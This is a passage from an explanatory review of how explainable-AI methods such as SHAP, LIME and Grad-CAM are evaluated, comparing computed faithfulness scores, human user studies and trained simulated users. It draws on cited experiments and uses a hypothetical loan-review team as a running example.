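| Each feature from a separate real record (joint-marginal) | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Records similar to the case (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Altered cases with a different output (counterfactual) | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
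| Records with a particular model output (filtered conditional) | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No version reliably changed accuracy, but confidence was higher than in the control for all eight, most clearly for the conditional, counterfactual and average-based versions. If half the decisions without an explanation came with strong confidence, an odds ratio of 1.58 would raise that share to about 61%. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, but the ratios don't measure how often people accepted a wrong risk score.

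The accuracy results are also less precise than you might expect from 3,735 reviews. If people are right 80% of the time without explanations, the joint-marginal version's odds ratio of 1.19 would raise that to about 83%, with a margin of error from roughly 77% to 87%. The study found no evidence of a benefit, but the results don't rule out one large enough to be useful to a bank.

People found the two versions with the best computed scores the most confusing: the filtered conditional version, which was the sparsest and had the best insertion score, and the zero-based version, which had the best deletion score. The typical decision also took about 16% longer with the zero-based version. Across all eight versions, the rank correlation with clarity, calculated from the published averages, is about −0.7 for insertion and −0.4 for deletion, counting better scores as higher. With so few versions,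 a rank correlation needs to reach about 0.74 in size to be statistically significant, so these results don't prove that better scores make explanations less clear, but they do make a strong positive relationship unlikely for this group of methods.

The researchers also analyzed individual cases. No computed score was associated with higher clarity or confidence, and sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence. This contradicts the assumption behind sparsity scores, although the interface may have weakened the test. Every chart showed four bars, so sparser explanations did not look shorter, and participants could notice sparsity only as one tall bar beside three small ones.

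### Similar methods and missing failures

Most of these studies compared methods that already worked adequately. Nguyen and colleagues had planned to include saliency maps, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, but dropped them after a pilot because the heatmaps looked too noisy to be useful. Liedeker and colleagues used only counterfactuals that worked, and Oliveira e Silva and colleagues used only versions of SHAP. Such studies test whether scores can rank decent methods, but provide less evidence on whether scores can identify bad ones, which is the main purpose of screening.

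A narrow range of quality also shrinks correlations. If human results rise steadily with the score and scatter around the trend by the same amount everywhere, the correlation among a narrower group is:

narrow r = r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation over all methods, and u is the spread of scores in the narrow group divided by the spread over all methods. If a score had a correlation of 0.7 over good and bad methods, its correlation would be only about 0.31 in a group with a third of the spread. This is a reason not to dismiss a score after one weak correlation, but it is not evidence that any existing score would reach 0.7 over a wider range of methods.

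The two studies that included a deliberately uninformative heatmap give mixed evidence on whether testing with people can identify a bad method. In Colin and colleagues' experiment, the control heatmap came last on both tasks where explanations helped. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, the heatmap made without the AI did about as well as Grad-CAM, perhaps because people could often judge the label from the picture alone. Neither study reports computed scores for the uninformative heatmap. Nguyen and colleagues' heatmap would probably have scored highly on overlap with the object, because the software that produced it finds objects.

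Even a perfect score might not match human results if the methods barely differ in their effects on people. *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (2022) notes that one study found only a small benefit from showing a saliency map at all, so the effect of switching saliency methods could be too small to observe. Baer and colleagues add that the methods in such comparisons also differ in appearance and complexity, and often have similar scores. Larger or more consistent differences are easier to detect. In *The Explanation Game* (2020), for example, picking the words with the most attention worked better than picking them by gradients, both for human readers and for a trained model that stood in for them.

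Agreement with computed scores also depends on which human result a study uses, because methods can differ in people's ratings but not in their performance, or the reverse. In Kares and colleagues' study, performance differed between methods but satisfaction and trust did not. In Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' study, clarity and confidence differed but accuracy did not. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) measured ratings and performance in the same people. Those who were more satisfied with their practice session tended to make fewer errors in the test (r = −0.39), but satisfaction with the agent had almost no relationship with errors (r = −0.07).

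The loan-review team's four versions of SHAP closely match the marginal, filtered conditional, average-based and zero-based versions in Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' study. If the team kept the two with the best insertion scores in that study, it would keep the two that participants found most confusing. It also couldn't expect the two that participants found clearest to lead to more correct decisions, the outcome it chose, because none of the four reliably improved accuracy.

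## Why a good score may not mean a useful explanation

Comparisons of real explanation methods can't isolate the effect of faithfulness, because the methods also differ in appearance and complexity. Baer and colleagues avoided this problem by building one kind of explanation and making it wrong by fixed amounts.

### An experiment that varied only faithfulness

Each of the 200 participants saw 40 jagged curves and predicted whether an AI would label each one Class A or Class B. The "AI" was a simple rule based on one stretch of each curve, 15% of its length, that contained an added peak (Class A) or valley (Class B). Random ups and downs of similar size filled the rest, so people could hardly find the important stretch without help.

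A heatmap marked the part of each curve that participants should look at. One group saw it in the correct place. For the other three groups, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it was in the correct place. The heatmaps were otherwise alike. Even a fully correct heatmap didn't reveal the answer, because participants still had to see whether it covered a peak or a valley. They practised on 20 curves with feedback, then made predictions for 20 more without feedback.

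Average accuracy on those 20 was 69.0% with fully correct heatmaps, 62.5% at the 85% level, 54.4% at 70% and 52.5% at 55%, compared with 50% for guessing.

A test may find no significant difference because there is no effect or because the study was too small to detect one. To separate these cases, Baer and colleagues ran two tests on each comparison. The first checks for any drop in accuracy. The second, a non-inferiority test, checks whether the data rule out a drop of 10 percentage points (two extra mistakes in 20 curves) or more.

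| Change in correctness | Drop in accuracy (points) | 95% confidence interval | Drop detected? | Drop of 10 points ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% to 85% | 6.6 | −1.7 to 14.8 | No | No |
| 100% to 70% | 14.6 | 7.0 to 22.2 | Yes | No |
| 100% to 55% | 16.5 | 9.0 to 24.0 | Yes | No |
| 85% to 70% | 8.1 | 1.9 to 14.2 | Yes | No |
| 70% to 55% | 1.9 | −3.2 to 7.0 | No | Yes |

In the first row, the true drop in accuracy between the 100% and 85% levels could be anywhere from zero to almost 15 points, so the study doesn't show that people tolerate small errors. The last row rules out a large drop, but accuracy at the 70% level was already so close to guessing that it had little room to fall.

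The averages also hide a split between participants. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 curves right, while many others stayed near chance. At the 70% and 55% levels, nobody got more than 15 right. Lower faithfulness seems to have reduced the number of people who worked out how to use the heatmap, but many did not work it out even with perfect faithfulness. Across all four groups, about one participant in nine described only the heatmap, not the curve underneath, when asked what pattern the AI used.

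### Large faults and small differences

These results suggest that, when screening methods, large faults in faithfulness matter and small differences may not. This is an inference, because the experiment didn't test real explanation methods. It measured correctness as percentage overlap with a known right answer, and nobody can convert a deletion score into that percentage. A team therefore can't tell whether two candidate methods differ by the equivalent of 5 percentage points of correctness or 30.

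If the inference is right, a score could separate bad methods from good ones and still fail to rank the good ones. Here are six hypothetical methods:

| Method | Computed score | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 52% |
| B | 0.35 | 54% |
| C | 0.40 | 53% |
| D | 0.80 | 70% |
| E | 0.85 | 66% |
| F | 0.90 | 68% |

Over all six methods, the correlation between score and accuracy is 0.97. Among D, E and F alone it is −0.5, so a researcher who compared only those three would conclude that the score was worthless. A narrow range of quality can reverse a correlation as well as weaken it, an effect statisticians call range restriction. A researcher who kept the top three methods would still have the best one, but a hospital that deployed F would be using a method 2 points less accurate than the best.

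In the heatmap experiment, the correlation between correctness and accuracy is also weaker when only the 100% and 85% groups are included. It is about 0.35 across all 200 participants, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, and about 0.15 for those two groups alone.

Range restriction can hide a real link between scores and usefulness. In other cases the link itself is weak, for several different reasons.

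### Scores that measure the wrong property

Some faithfulness scores don't measure faithfulness well. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, describes a deliberately wrong attribution called Fake-CAM that can beat leading methods on existing scores.

Even a perfect measure of faithfulness might be the wrong one for the task. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) proves that, once people can see a model's prediction, an explanation calculated only from the model can't tell them anything more about whether the prediction is right unless they add knowledge of their own. In the paper's example, an alien who knows no human language learns that a model filed an article under sport because of the word "basketball". This tells the alien something about the model, but not whether sport is the right category. A human reader can judge that because they know what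 basketball is.

A faithfulness score doesn't measure whether the loan-review team's officers know enough to spot a bad reason, so the team has to test that with the officers.

High faithfulness does not show that the model relies on sensible evidence. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), one training technique made image models more robust to changes in a misleading shortcut, but the faithfulness score of their explanations could fall. A team that chose a model by that score alone might pick the less robust one.

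### Displays that people misread

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowd workers 150 short English sentences from reviews, with the words shaded in different strengths of red. The workers rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, from 1 to 7. The shading was random, and the workers only had to report the importance it showed.

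Colour strength had by far the largest effect on the workers' ratings. But when the colour was equally strong, they gave higher ratings to longer words, up to about eight letters, and to words with strongly positive or negative meanings. Some workers mixed in their own opinions. One gave a red full stop a 3 because they couldn't see why it would matter. Word length also affected ratings in a German study and in a third study that used real attributions from Integrated Gradients.

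Replacing the shading with bar charts removed the effect of word length. A bar chart and a shaded sentence can show the same attributions, and they would then get the same computed score, so the team has to test the display it will use.

In an earlier experiment, in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 people used saliency maps to judge whether a network had relied more on a picture or on the caption printed on it. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were about as likely to feel very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

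People can also read a display correctly and then draw too broad a conclusion from it. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) cites studies in which users assumed that an explanation of one output applied to the whole model. A loan officer who sees that low savings counted heavily against one applicant may expect the same for the next applicant, although the model may weigh savings very differently in that case.

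### What people already believe

The curve experiment used abstract data so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. Loan officers know a lot about loans, and their beliefs may affect their decisions more than any explanation does.

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* also reports an experiment in which 242 participants used a person's age and education to guess whether that person earned more than $50,000. Participants saw an AI's prediction and the feature that supposedly mattered most to it. When the researchers renamed the features "A" and "B", which left participants with little to go on, they agreed with the AI 70.6% of the time. With the real names, agreement was 54.3%.

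Among the 70 people who believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both, agreement with the AI depended more on its prediction than on its explanation. When the prediction matched what they would expect, they agreed with it 90.7% of the time if the explanation highlighted education and 83.6% if it highlighted age, a difference of 7 points. When the prediction went against their expectations, agreement was about 60 points lower, at 22% to 25%, whichever feature the explanation highlighted.

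A more faithful explanation can't improve a decision if the person making it doesn't read the explanation, and some people hardly look. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), participants thought aloud as they worked. Those with a strong first impression sometimes ignored the AI's prediction, or accepted it without checking the explanation when they agreed with it.

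### Laboratory tasks and real decisions

Many user studies, including the one with the curves, use forward simulation. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tests whether results from that task carry over to decisions people make with an AI's help.

Both online experiments used the same 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. Its explanations were either four similar meals or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In the second, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's recommendation with explanations.

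People who predicted the AI's answer were right 64% of the time whether the explanation showed similar meals or listed ingredients, and 62% of them preferred the similar meals. Among those who made their own judgement, 63% preferred the ingredient lists. Their overall accuracy again didn't differ significantly, but when the AI was wrong they did clearly better with similar meals, giving the right answer 63% of the time, compared with 48% with ingredient lists.

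A researcher who ran only the first experiment would have found two equally good explanations and missed the difference that matters most for reliance. Buçinca and colleagues think the reason is attention, because people can't predict an AI's answer without studying its explanation but can decide about a meal without doing so. In a third study, 11 people made the real decision while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar meals, as in the prediction task. Having to talk may have made them pay more attention.

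Baer and colleagues defend forward simulation as a minimum requirement. They argue that an explanation is unlikely to improve real decisions if it can't help people predict what a simple AI will do in a controlled setting. The task is therefore better suited to ruling explanations out than to choosing the best one.

The mix of cases can also change which explanation method comes out best. In *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Labarta, Kulicheva and colleagues (2024) showed 139 people images, each with its true label and an explanation, but hid the model's answers. Participants judged whether the model had been right in each case. It was right in half of them. The table shows three of the six kinds of explanation. "Confidence scores" are the model's confidence in its top three answers.

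| Explanation | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores | 75.2% | 64.4% | 69.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 78.4% | 42.1% | 60.3% |
| SHAP | 33.5% | 78.1% | 55.8% |

If p is the share of cases in which the model is right, then:

overall accuracy = p × (accuracy when right) + (1 − p) × (accuracy when wrong)

If people's responses to correct and incorrect predictions didn't depend on how common each was, then with a model that is right 90% of the time, people would correctly judge whether it was right in 75% of cases using Grad-CAM and 38% using SHAP. On difficult cases where the model is right only 30% of the time, SHAP would do better, by 65% to 53%. Much of this is because people who saw SHAP heatmaps mostly said the model was wrong, even when it was right.

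The confidence scores did significantly better overall than any of the five heatmap methods. A benchmark of feature attributions would have left them out, because a confidence score doesn't identify any pixels to delete.

### Liking is not performance

In the meal experiment, people preferred the ingredient lists, although the similar meals helped them more when the AI was wrong. Ratings were also a poor guide in the curve experiment. At the 70% and 55% levels, where accuracy was close to guessing, about four in ten participants still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those who had fully correct heatmaps. Ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.28 to 0.43 in the fully correct group, but the correlations were mostly near zero in the other groups, so ratings would be least informative to a researcher when the explanations were poor.

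People may trust a model more when they understand its explanation less. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) compared six ways of displaying explanations of biased models. People understood LIME best, with an average comprehension score of 41.2 and a trust score of 50.2. The display they trusted most scored 58.3 for trust but 23.9 for comprehension. Because the models were biased, lower trust was probably the better response.

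Accurate information can raise trust without helping anyone. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicted that every Black man would fail the American bar exam and that everyone else would pass. They showed 83 people its predictions with varying amounts of true but unhelpful detail, such as its 93.7% accuracy. They didn't tell participants that predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time.

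People who saw the most detail agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. They also followed the model more often when it was wrong and were more satisfied with the explanation. Nobody in any group fully identified what the model was using.

### Random explanations as a control

*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps and found that the maps made no difference to performance more often than they improved it, and sometimes made it worse. A study that only compares explanations with one another can't detect either result.

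Comparing results with guessing isn't enough either. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, asked 796 people which of two models would better predict the prices of new Airbnb listings. Participants saw each model's prediction and error for one listing, with a bar chart of the most important features. The bars showed random numbers for some participants and, for others, SHAP values or the weights from ridge or lasso regression, two kinds of linear model.

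| Bar chart | Correct with 19 features | Correct with 27 features | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| Ridge weights | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Lasso weights | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| SHAP values | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

Random numbers contain no information about the models, yet people who saw them were right 60.2% of the time in the 27-feature version. Dinu and colleagues suggest that these people picked the model with the smaller displayed error, despite instructions not to rely on it. That strategy would be right in six of the ten comparisons with 27 features and five of the ten with 19, which is very close to the actual results.

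The other results look weaker when compared with the random-number control. Lasso's 54.2% is slightly better than guessing but below the control's 54.8%. With 27 features, SHAP beats guessing by 19.5 points but the control by only 9.3. That lead may be partly due to an easier choice, because the two models behind the SHAP charts differed more in accuracy than the pairs behind the ridge and lasso charts.

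A chart of random numbers can't replace the no-explanation control. Comparing an explanation with random numbers shows whether its content helps, but the chart itself might distract or mislead people. An explanation could therefore beat random numbers and still be worse than no explanation.

### Why faithfulness is still worth requiring

Skipping faithfulness scores and choosing whichever method works best with people is risky. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and warn that an explanation that is plausible but not faithful may be the worst case. For example, a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend may believe that the reasons shown with it are the model's real ones, even if they are not.

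An explanation method can do well in a user study even if its explanations are false. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although every highlight was false. Such a system would be useful for warning users about errors. But an American lender could not legally copy its highlighted words into a refusal letter, because they would not be the model's real reasons.

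Expert ratings could favour a misleading explanation. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) showed experts in law and criminal justice explanations of a bail model that used race and gender. The experts were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model when the explanation left out both features and included ones they considered relevant, such as previous time in jail, than when it showed the model's actual rules.

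The kind of faithfulness score matters here. Some scores, often called fidelity, only check how often a simple explanatory model gives the same output as the original:

fidelity = 1 − average disagreement between the two models

Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still mislead, because one feature can stand in for another. Suppose everyone from one ethnic group lived in one postcode, and nobody else did. A rule based on postcode would then match every prediction of a model that used ethnicity. To tell the two apart, a tester has to change one feature while holding the other fixed, which creates an applicant who doesn't exist in the data.

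An explanation simpler than the model can't be faithful to it in every respect, so Jacovi and Goldberg recommend measuring degrees of faithfulness and deciding how much is enough for a given use. The evidence from the curve experiment supports setting such a minimum more than it supports ranking methods. The loan-review team could reject any feature attribution that does no better than random numbers on a well-chosen faithfulness test, even if its officers like it, and ignore small differences among the rest.

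## Screening methods with trained simulated users

A faithfulness score doesn't depend on whether a loan officer will use the explanation to predict if an applicant will repay or to check if the model relied on the applicant's age. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) introduced SimEvals, which tests explanations for a specific use. It trains a machine-learning model to answer the user's question from the information a study participant would see, then measures how often the model is right. They built it to help researchers choose which explanation methods to include in a user study, not to replace the study.

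### How SimEvals work

The loan-review team's officers will see an application, the model's score and an explanation, and must judge whether the applicant would repay. To test one version of SHAP, the team would take four steps:

1. Collect what an officer would see for each of many past loans. If an application has 20 features, that means 20 values, the model's score and 20 attributions.
2. Label each example with the right answer to the study's question, here whether the borrower repaid. In a forward-simulation study, the label would be the model's output.
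3. Train a simulated user on these examples, much as participants practise with feedback.
4. Measure its accuracy on loans that were not in the training examples.

The team repeats this for every candidate and for a control without explanations. It then calculates:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

This gain means the same thing for every kind of explanation. A deletion score doesn't apply to similar past cases, but a simulated user can take either a past case or a list of attributions as input. The team could therefore compare all 12 candidates on one scale, which it can't do with its other scores.

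In some studies, users answer a question about a whole model, such as whether its training data contained an error. Such a question has only one right answer per model, so Chen and colleagues train many models, some on faulty data, and build each example for the simulated user from many explanations of one model.

### Three comparisons with people

Chen and colleagues compared simulated users with people on three tasks. The explanation methods included Anchors and generalised additive models (GAMs). Anchors finds a rule, such as "over 40 and married", under which the model's output almost always stays the same. A GAM adds up a separate effect for each feature, so it is simple enough to read directly.

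| Task | Information shown | Simulated user | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | No explanation | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Counterfactual question | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Missing-value bug | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
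| | Model's predictions only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

**Forward simulation.** The human results come from Hase and Bansal's experiment with census records. The methods rank in the same order for simulated users and people, but this is the weakest of the three comparisons because people answered without the explanations in view, whereas the simulated user could still see LIME's explanations, including LIME's estimate of the model's output.

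Chen and colleagues also ran a version with only LIME's weights. Its simulated user was more accurate than the one for Anchors after 1,000 training examples (96.3% versus 93.7%), but about 3 points less accurate after 16, 32 or 100. Hase and Bansal's students studied 16 examples, so a team that trained its simulated users on the same number might have preferred Anchors.

**Counterfactual questions.** Chen and colleagues ran this study themselves, with 20 crowd workers in each arm. Participants saw the height, length and price of a piece of furniture and said whether making it longer would raise the price. They practised on 15 items and answered questions about 15 more. Each item had its own invented pricing formula, so memorising one formula would not help with the others.

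A simplified formula shows why LIME helped and SHAP didn't. Suppose lengths are spread evenly from 7 to 17 and the price depends on length like this:

price = 30 − (length − 12)²

An item of length 11 and one of length 13 both cost 29, while the average price is about 21.7. SHAP therefore gives length a contribution of about +7.3 in both cases. But making the item slightly longer raises the price at 11 and lowers it at 13. A line fitted close to each point, as in LIME, shows this difference because it slopes up at 11 and down at 13.

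The simulated user for LIME was right 93% of the time after only four training examples. People varied much more. Their scores with LIME had a standard deviation of 28 points, compared with 14 for SHAP. Chen and colleagues think many participants, but not all, worked out how to use LIME.

The type of simulated user also mattered. When the researchers replaced their neural network with a model made of decision trees, every simulated user scored 48% after training on 16 examples. With 64 examples, the one trained on LIME explanations reached 99.6%, while the others stayed near 50%. A team that stopped at 16 examples would have concluded that no explanation helped.

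Missing-value bugs can arise when people fill gaps in data with the average, a common shortcut. Chen and colleagues replaced the ages of some high earners with the average age, 38, and tested whether simulated users could tell if a model had trained on the altered data. Simulated users given SHAP explanations were right 63% of the time with one record per question, 84% with ten and almost always with 100. The researchers therefore showed people charts of 1,000 records at once.

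The result for GAM depended on how many records had the fault. The simulated user for GAM was perfect when the fault affected 30% of the high earners but scored only 59% when it affected 5%, slightly below LIME's 61%. A team should test the version of the problem that its users will face.

### Which differences carried over

Every gap of 24 points or more between simulated users reappeared as a significant difference between people. Of the smaller gaps, only LIME's 11-point lead over no explanation in forward simulation did. In the furniture task, the simulated user did 4.6 points better with SHAP than without an explanation, while people did 7.2 points worse, though not significantly. In the missing-value task, the simulated user did 8.6 points better with LIME than with the predictions alone, but people showed no significant difference. Chen and colleagues advise researchers to act only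 on statistically significant differences between simulated users.

LIME was the best explanation for the furniture question and the worst for the missing-value bug, and the simulated users ranked it correctly in both cases. Random rankings would have put the right explanations on top in all three tasks about once in 18 times. This is encouraging, but it comes from three tasks, and Chen and colleagues chose the furniture task partly because they expected SHAP to fail at it.

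In pilots of the furniture study, people struggled with three or more features, so the researchers used two in the final version. An early definition of the importance scores led many people to assume that a positive score for length meant a longer item would cost more, so the researchers shortened the definition. Simulated users don't read the instructions, so testing with them could not have revealed that problem.

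### The fraud test

Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, tested SimEvals on a real task by comparing simulated users with the professional fraud analysts in a follow-up to Jesus and colleagues' experiment. Both decided whether online payments were fraudulent, using the transaction, the model's fraud score and, except in the control condition, an explanation that named six of 112 features.

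The measure was the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions:

loss = 1 − (revenue from the decisions made / revenue from perfect decisions)

If perfect decisions would earn $100,000 and an analyst's decisions earn $90,000, the loss is 10%. The table gives 90% confidence intervals in brackets. The "fraud model" column shows the loss from using the original model alone on the same transactions.

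| Explanation | Fraud model | Simulated user | Analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TreeInterpreter | 10.2% | 7.1% (5.4–8.7) | 10.0% (8.1–11.9) |
| LIME | 16.4% | 10.3% (6.1–13.1) | 11.6% (8.7–14.5) |
| TreeSHAP | 10.9% | 8.1% (5.2–10.5) | 9.7% (7.8–11.6) |
| None | 13.3% | 9.7% (4.7–12.7) | 9.2% (6.8–11.2) |

No explanation method significantly beat the control for either simulated users or analysts. Martin and colleagues conclude that the original researchers could have learned from SimEvals that they should look for better candidates.

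A simulated user could do fairly well here just by copying the fraud score. Martin and colleagues checked for this by comparing the simulated users with the fraud model, and each simulated user lost less revenue. The simulated users were therefore doing more than copying the score, but they may not have been using the explanations. The simulated user without an explanation cut the fraud model's loss by 27%, about as much as the ones with TreeSHAP (26%) and TreeInterpreter (30%). Much of the improvement probably came from training on the transactions themselves.

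The rows also cover different transactions, because the analysts saw new ones in each arm. The fraud model did worst on the LIME set, so those cases may have been harder. LIME's simulated user had the highest loss of the four but the largest improvement on the fraud model, at 37%.

### How much an agreement on "no difference" proves

Both comparisons may have been too small to detect a difference. TreeInterpreter's simulated user lost about a quarter less revenue than the control, which could matter a great deal to a payments company, but the intervals were too wide to distinguish the two. Martin and colleagues acknowledge the limited statistical power.

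Suppose a good screening method would find no difference in 95% of tests this small, and a worthless one in 90%. Finding no difference then raises the odds that the method is good by only about 6%. A more convincing test would add an explanation that is known to help, such as one that flags some of the frauds correctly. If simulated users and analysts both did better with it, their agreement about the other explanations would be stronger evidence that the method works.

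The estimates don't match closely either. LIME came last for both, but the control came third for simulated users and first for analysts. The rank correlation across the four rows is 0.2.

Martin and colleagues also calculated the probability that a simulated user gave a higher fraud estimate to a transaction the analyst had called fraudulent than to one the analyst had not. Guessing would give 0.5. The simulated users scored 0.68 to 0.73, so they predicted the analysts' decisions no better than the original fraud score, which scored 0.70 to 0.73. This doesn't invalidate SimEvals, which are meant to measure the information in an explanation rather than imitate people, but it gives no reason to trust a simulated user's estimate for a particular transaction.

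### Signals that people can't see

A trained simulated user can use any pattern that helps it predict the answer, however hard it is for a person to notice. For example, if an explanation method's attributions always ended in an odd digit when the borrower will default, a simulated user might learn to predict defaults almost perfectly, but a loan officer looking at a bar chart of the attributions would learn nothing.

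SimEvals don't check faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, which highlights punctuation whenever the model is wrong, would score very well. Chen and colleagues tell researchers to check faithfulness and stability separately, and to discount a high score if the explanation is long or complicated.

People can also do worse than guessing, because an explanation may suggest the wrong answer. In the furniture study, participants who saw SHAP explanations answered a yes-or-no question correctly 41.4% of the time. A simulated user is trained on the right answers, so it tends to unlearn a misleading rule or ignore the explanation. SimEvals are therefore poor at detecting explanations that will do harm.

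### Help that consists in saving effort

The opposite error is to miss an explanation that would help people. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already has the input and the model's output:

R(input, output, explanation) = R(input, output)

Here R is the best average result anyone could achieve with that information. The proof works because a computer calculates the explanation from the input and output, so the explanation can't contain anything about the case that they don't. An explanation can only help someone who fails to extract everything from the input.

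Explanations help simulated users because these users are not ideal, but more training brings them closer to ideal. In the forward-simulation test, the simulated user without an explanation improved from 82.3% after 16 examples to 88.7% after 1,000. The furniture task is different because the pricing model changes with every item, so LIME supplies information about the model that the item's measurements and price don't contain.

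The loan officers will work with one model every day. If the simulated users are trained on 50,000 past loans, they may extract nearly everything useful from the applications, and every explanation will appear to add nothing. An officer with five minutes per case might still benefit from seeing the three fields that matter. This would save time and attention, which test accuracy doesn't measure.

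Hiding the raw input is one way to look for this kind of help. Martin and colleagues trained simulated users on only the fraud score and the explanation. The loss barely changed for TreeInterpreter (7.2%, from 7.1% with the full transaction), rose somewhat for TreeSHAP (9.7%, from 8.1%) and rose significantly for LIME (15.2%, from 10.3%). LIME's explanations together included only 31 of the 112 features, whereas TreeInterpreter's included 104. The researchers suggest that analysts might work faster if they saw only the score and a TreeInterpreter explanation, but they didn't test this with analysts.

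Guo and colleagues also object that Chen and colleagues' measure misses information that is useful because it changes how people use what they already know. Suppose every loan application carried a note saying that the model is often wrong about self-employed people. The note could lead loan officers to rely more on their own judgement, but it can't improve a simulated user's accuracy because it is identical in every example.

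Their reanalysis of an earlier experiment may contain an example of this. People judged with an AI's help whether hotel reviews were fake. LIME heatmaps raised their accuracy by 10 points and heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 7, with overlapping margins of error. Random highlights contain no information about whether a review is fake, so a simulated user would have rated them useless.

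Guo and colleagues suggest first collecting people's decisions without explanations, then measuring what each explanation adds to those decisions:

added value = R(people's decisions, explanation) − R(people's decisions)

In a second experiment, where people judged whether product reviews were positive, this value was close to zero for every explanation, and none of the explanations clearly improved people's accuracy. A pilot without explanations would have been enough to predict that. For the loan-review team, such a pilot would mean asking some officers to judge past applications and giving those judgements to the simulated users as an extra input.

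### Simulated users with human limits

Later researchers have tried to give simulated users some of the limitations that people have. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, used decision trees only two levels deep and rounded every number to one significant figure. A version with limited attention added up the effects of only the two largest attributions. They compared explanations made to be as faithful as possible, short, stable across inputs, or both short and stable, rather than methods such as LIME and SHAP.

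The simulated users predicted 17 differences between these explanations. In a study of 156 people who diagnosed imaginary aliens, seven of the 17 were statistically significant, and none went significantly the other way. Among the better-scoring half of participants, whom the researchers picked out after seeing the results, 13 were significant. With a median of ten people per arm, the study could easily have missed real differences. But the researchers had also made agreement more likely by deliberately including test questions on which the simulated users did well only with the favoured explanation.

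A prediction can also be correct for the wrong reason. Both the simulated users and people did best on counterfactual questions with stable explanations, but many of the people who did well had ignored the explanations and worked out the rule from the practice examples. The predictions for people under time pressure, which relied on the limited-attention version of the simulated users, were the least accurate. None of the five predictions was significant across all participants.

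Simulated users can also be less capable than people. *CoAX* compared 335 people with three kinds of machine-learning model, each trained on ten examples of a forward-simulation task. Two of the three did better than people when the test stage included no explanations, but all three did worse when it included feature attributions. People judged whether the bars for one answer outweighed the bars for the other, while the models had to learn from ten examples to add the bars up. A team using such models might drop an explanation that people find easy.

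The same researchers built a simulated user that gradually forgets earlier examples and follows strategies they heard from 20 students thinking aloud. It assigned higher probabilities to people's actual answers than the machine-learning models did. But when people had feature attributions, it did worse than two of the three models on a measure that penalises extra adjustable parameters.

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, added the cost of effort. Their simulated user takes one second to read a number and two to do a sum, and chooses a strategy by weighing the chance of being right against the time it takes. One strategy adds up the features' contributions and measures how clearly they point one way:

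clarity = |sum of contributions| / sum of |contributions|

For the refused loan applicant, the contributions were −24 and −12, so clarity is 36/36 = 1. If they had been −24 and +20, clarity would be 4/44, or about 0.09, and the simulated user would take longer and make more mistakes. In a study of 340 people, this model fitted their answers better than the machine-learning models did. It also reproduced most of the main findings, including that people found rules harder to remember than weights.

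These more humanlike simulated users take a lot of work to build. Building both models required interviewing people about their strategies and then fitting the models' settings to hundreds of participants' answers, so a team would need to run a user study before it could screen any explanation methods. That may be worthwhile for a laboratory that plans many similar experiments, but probably not for a bank that plans only one.

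## Using language models and learned rating models in place of participants

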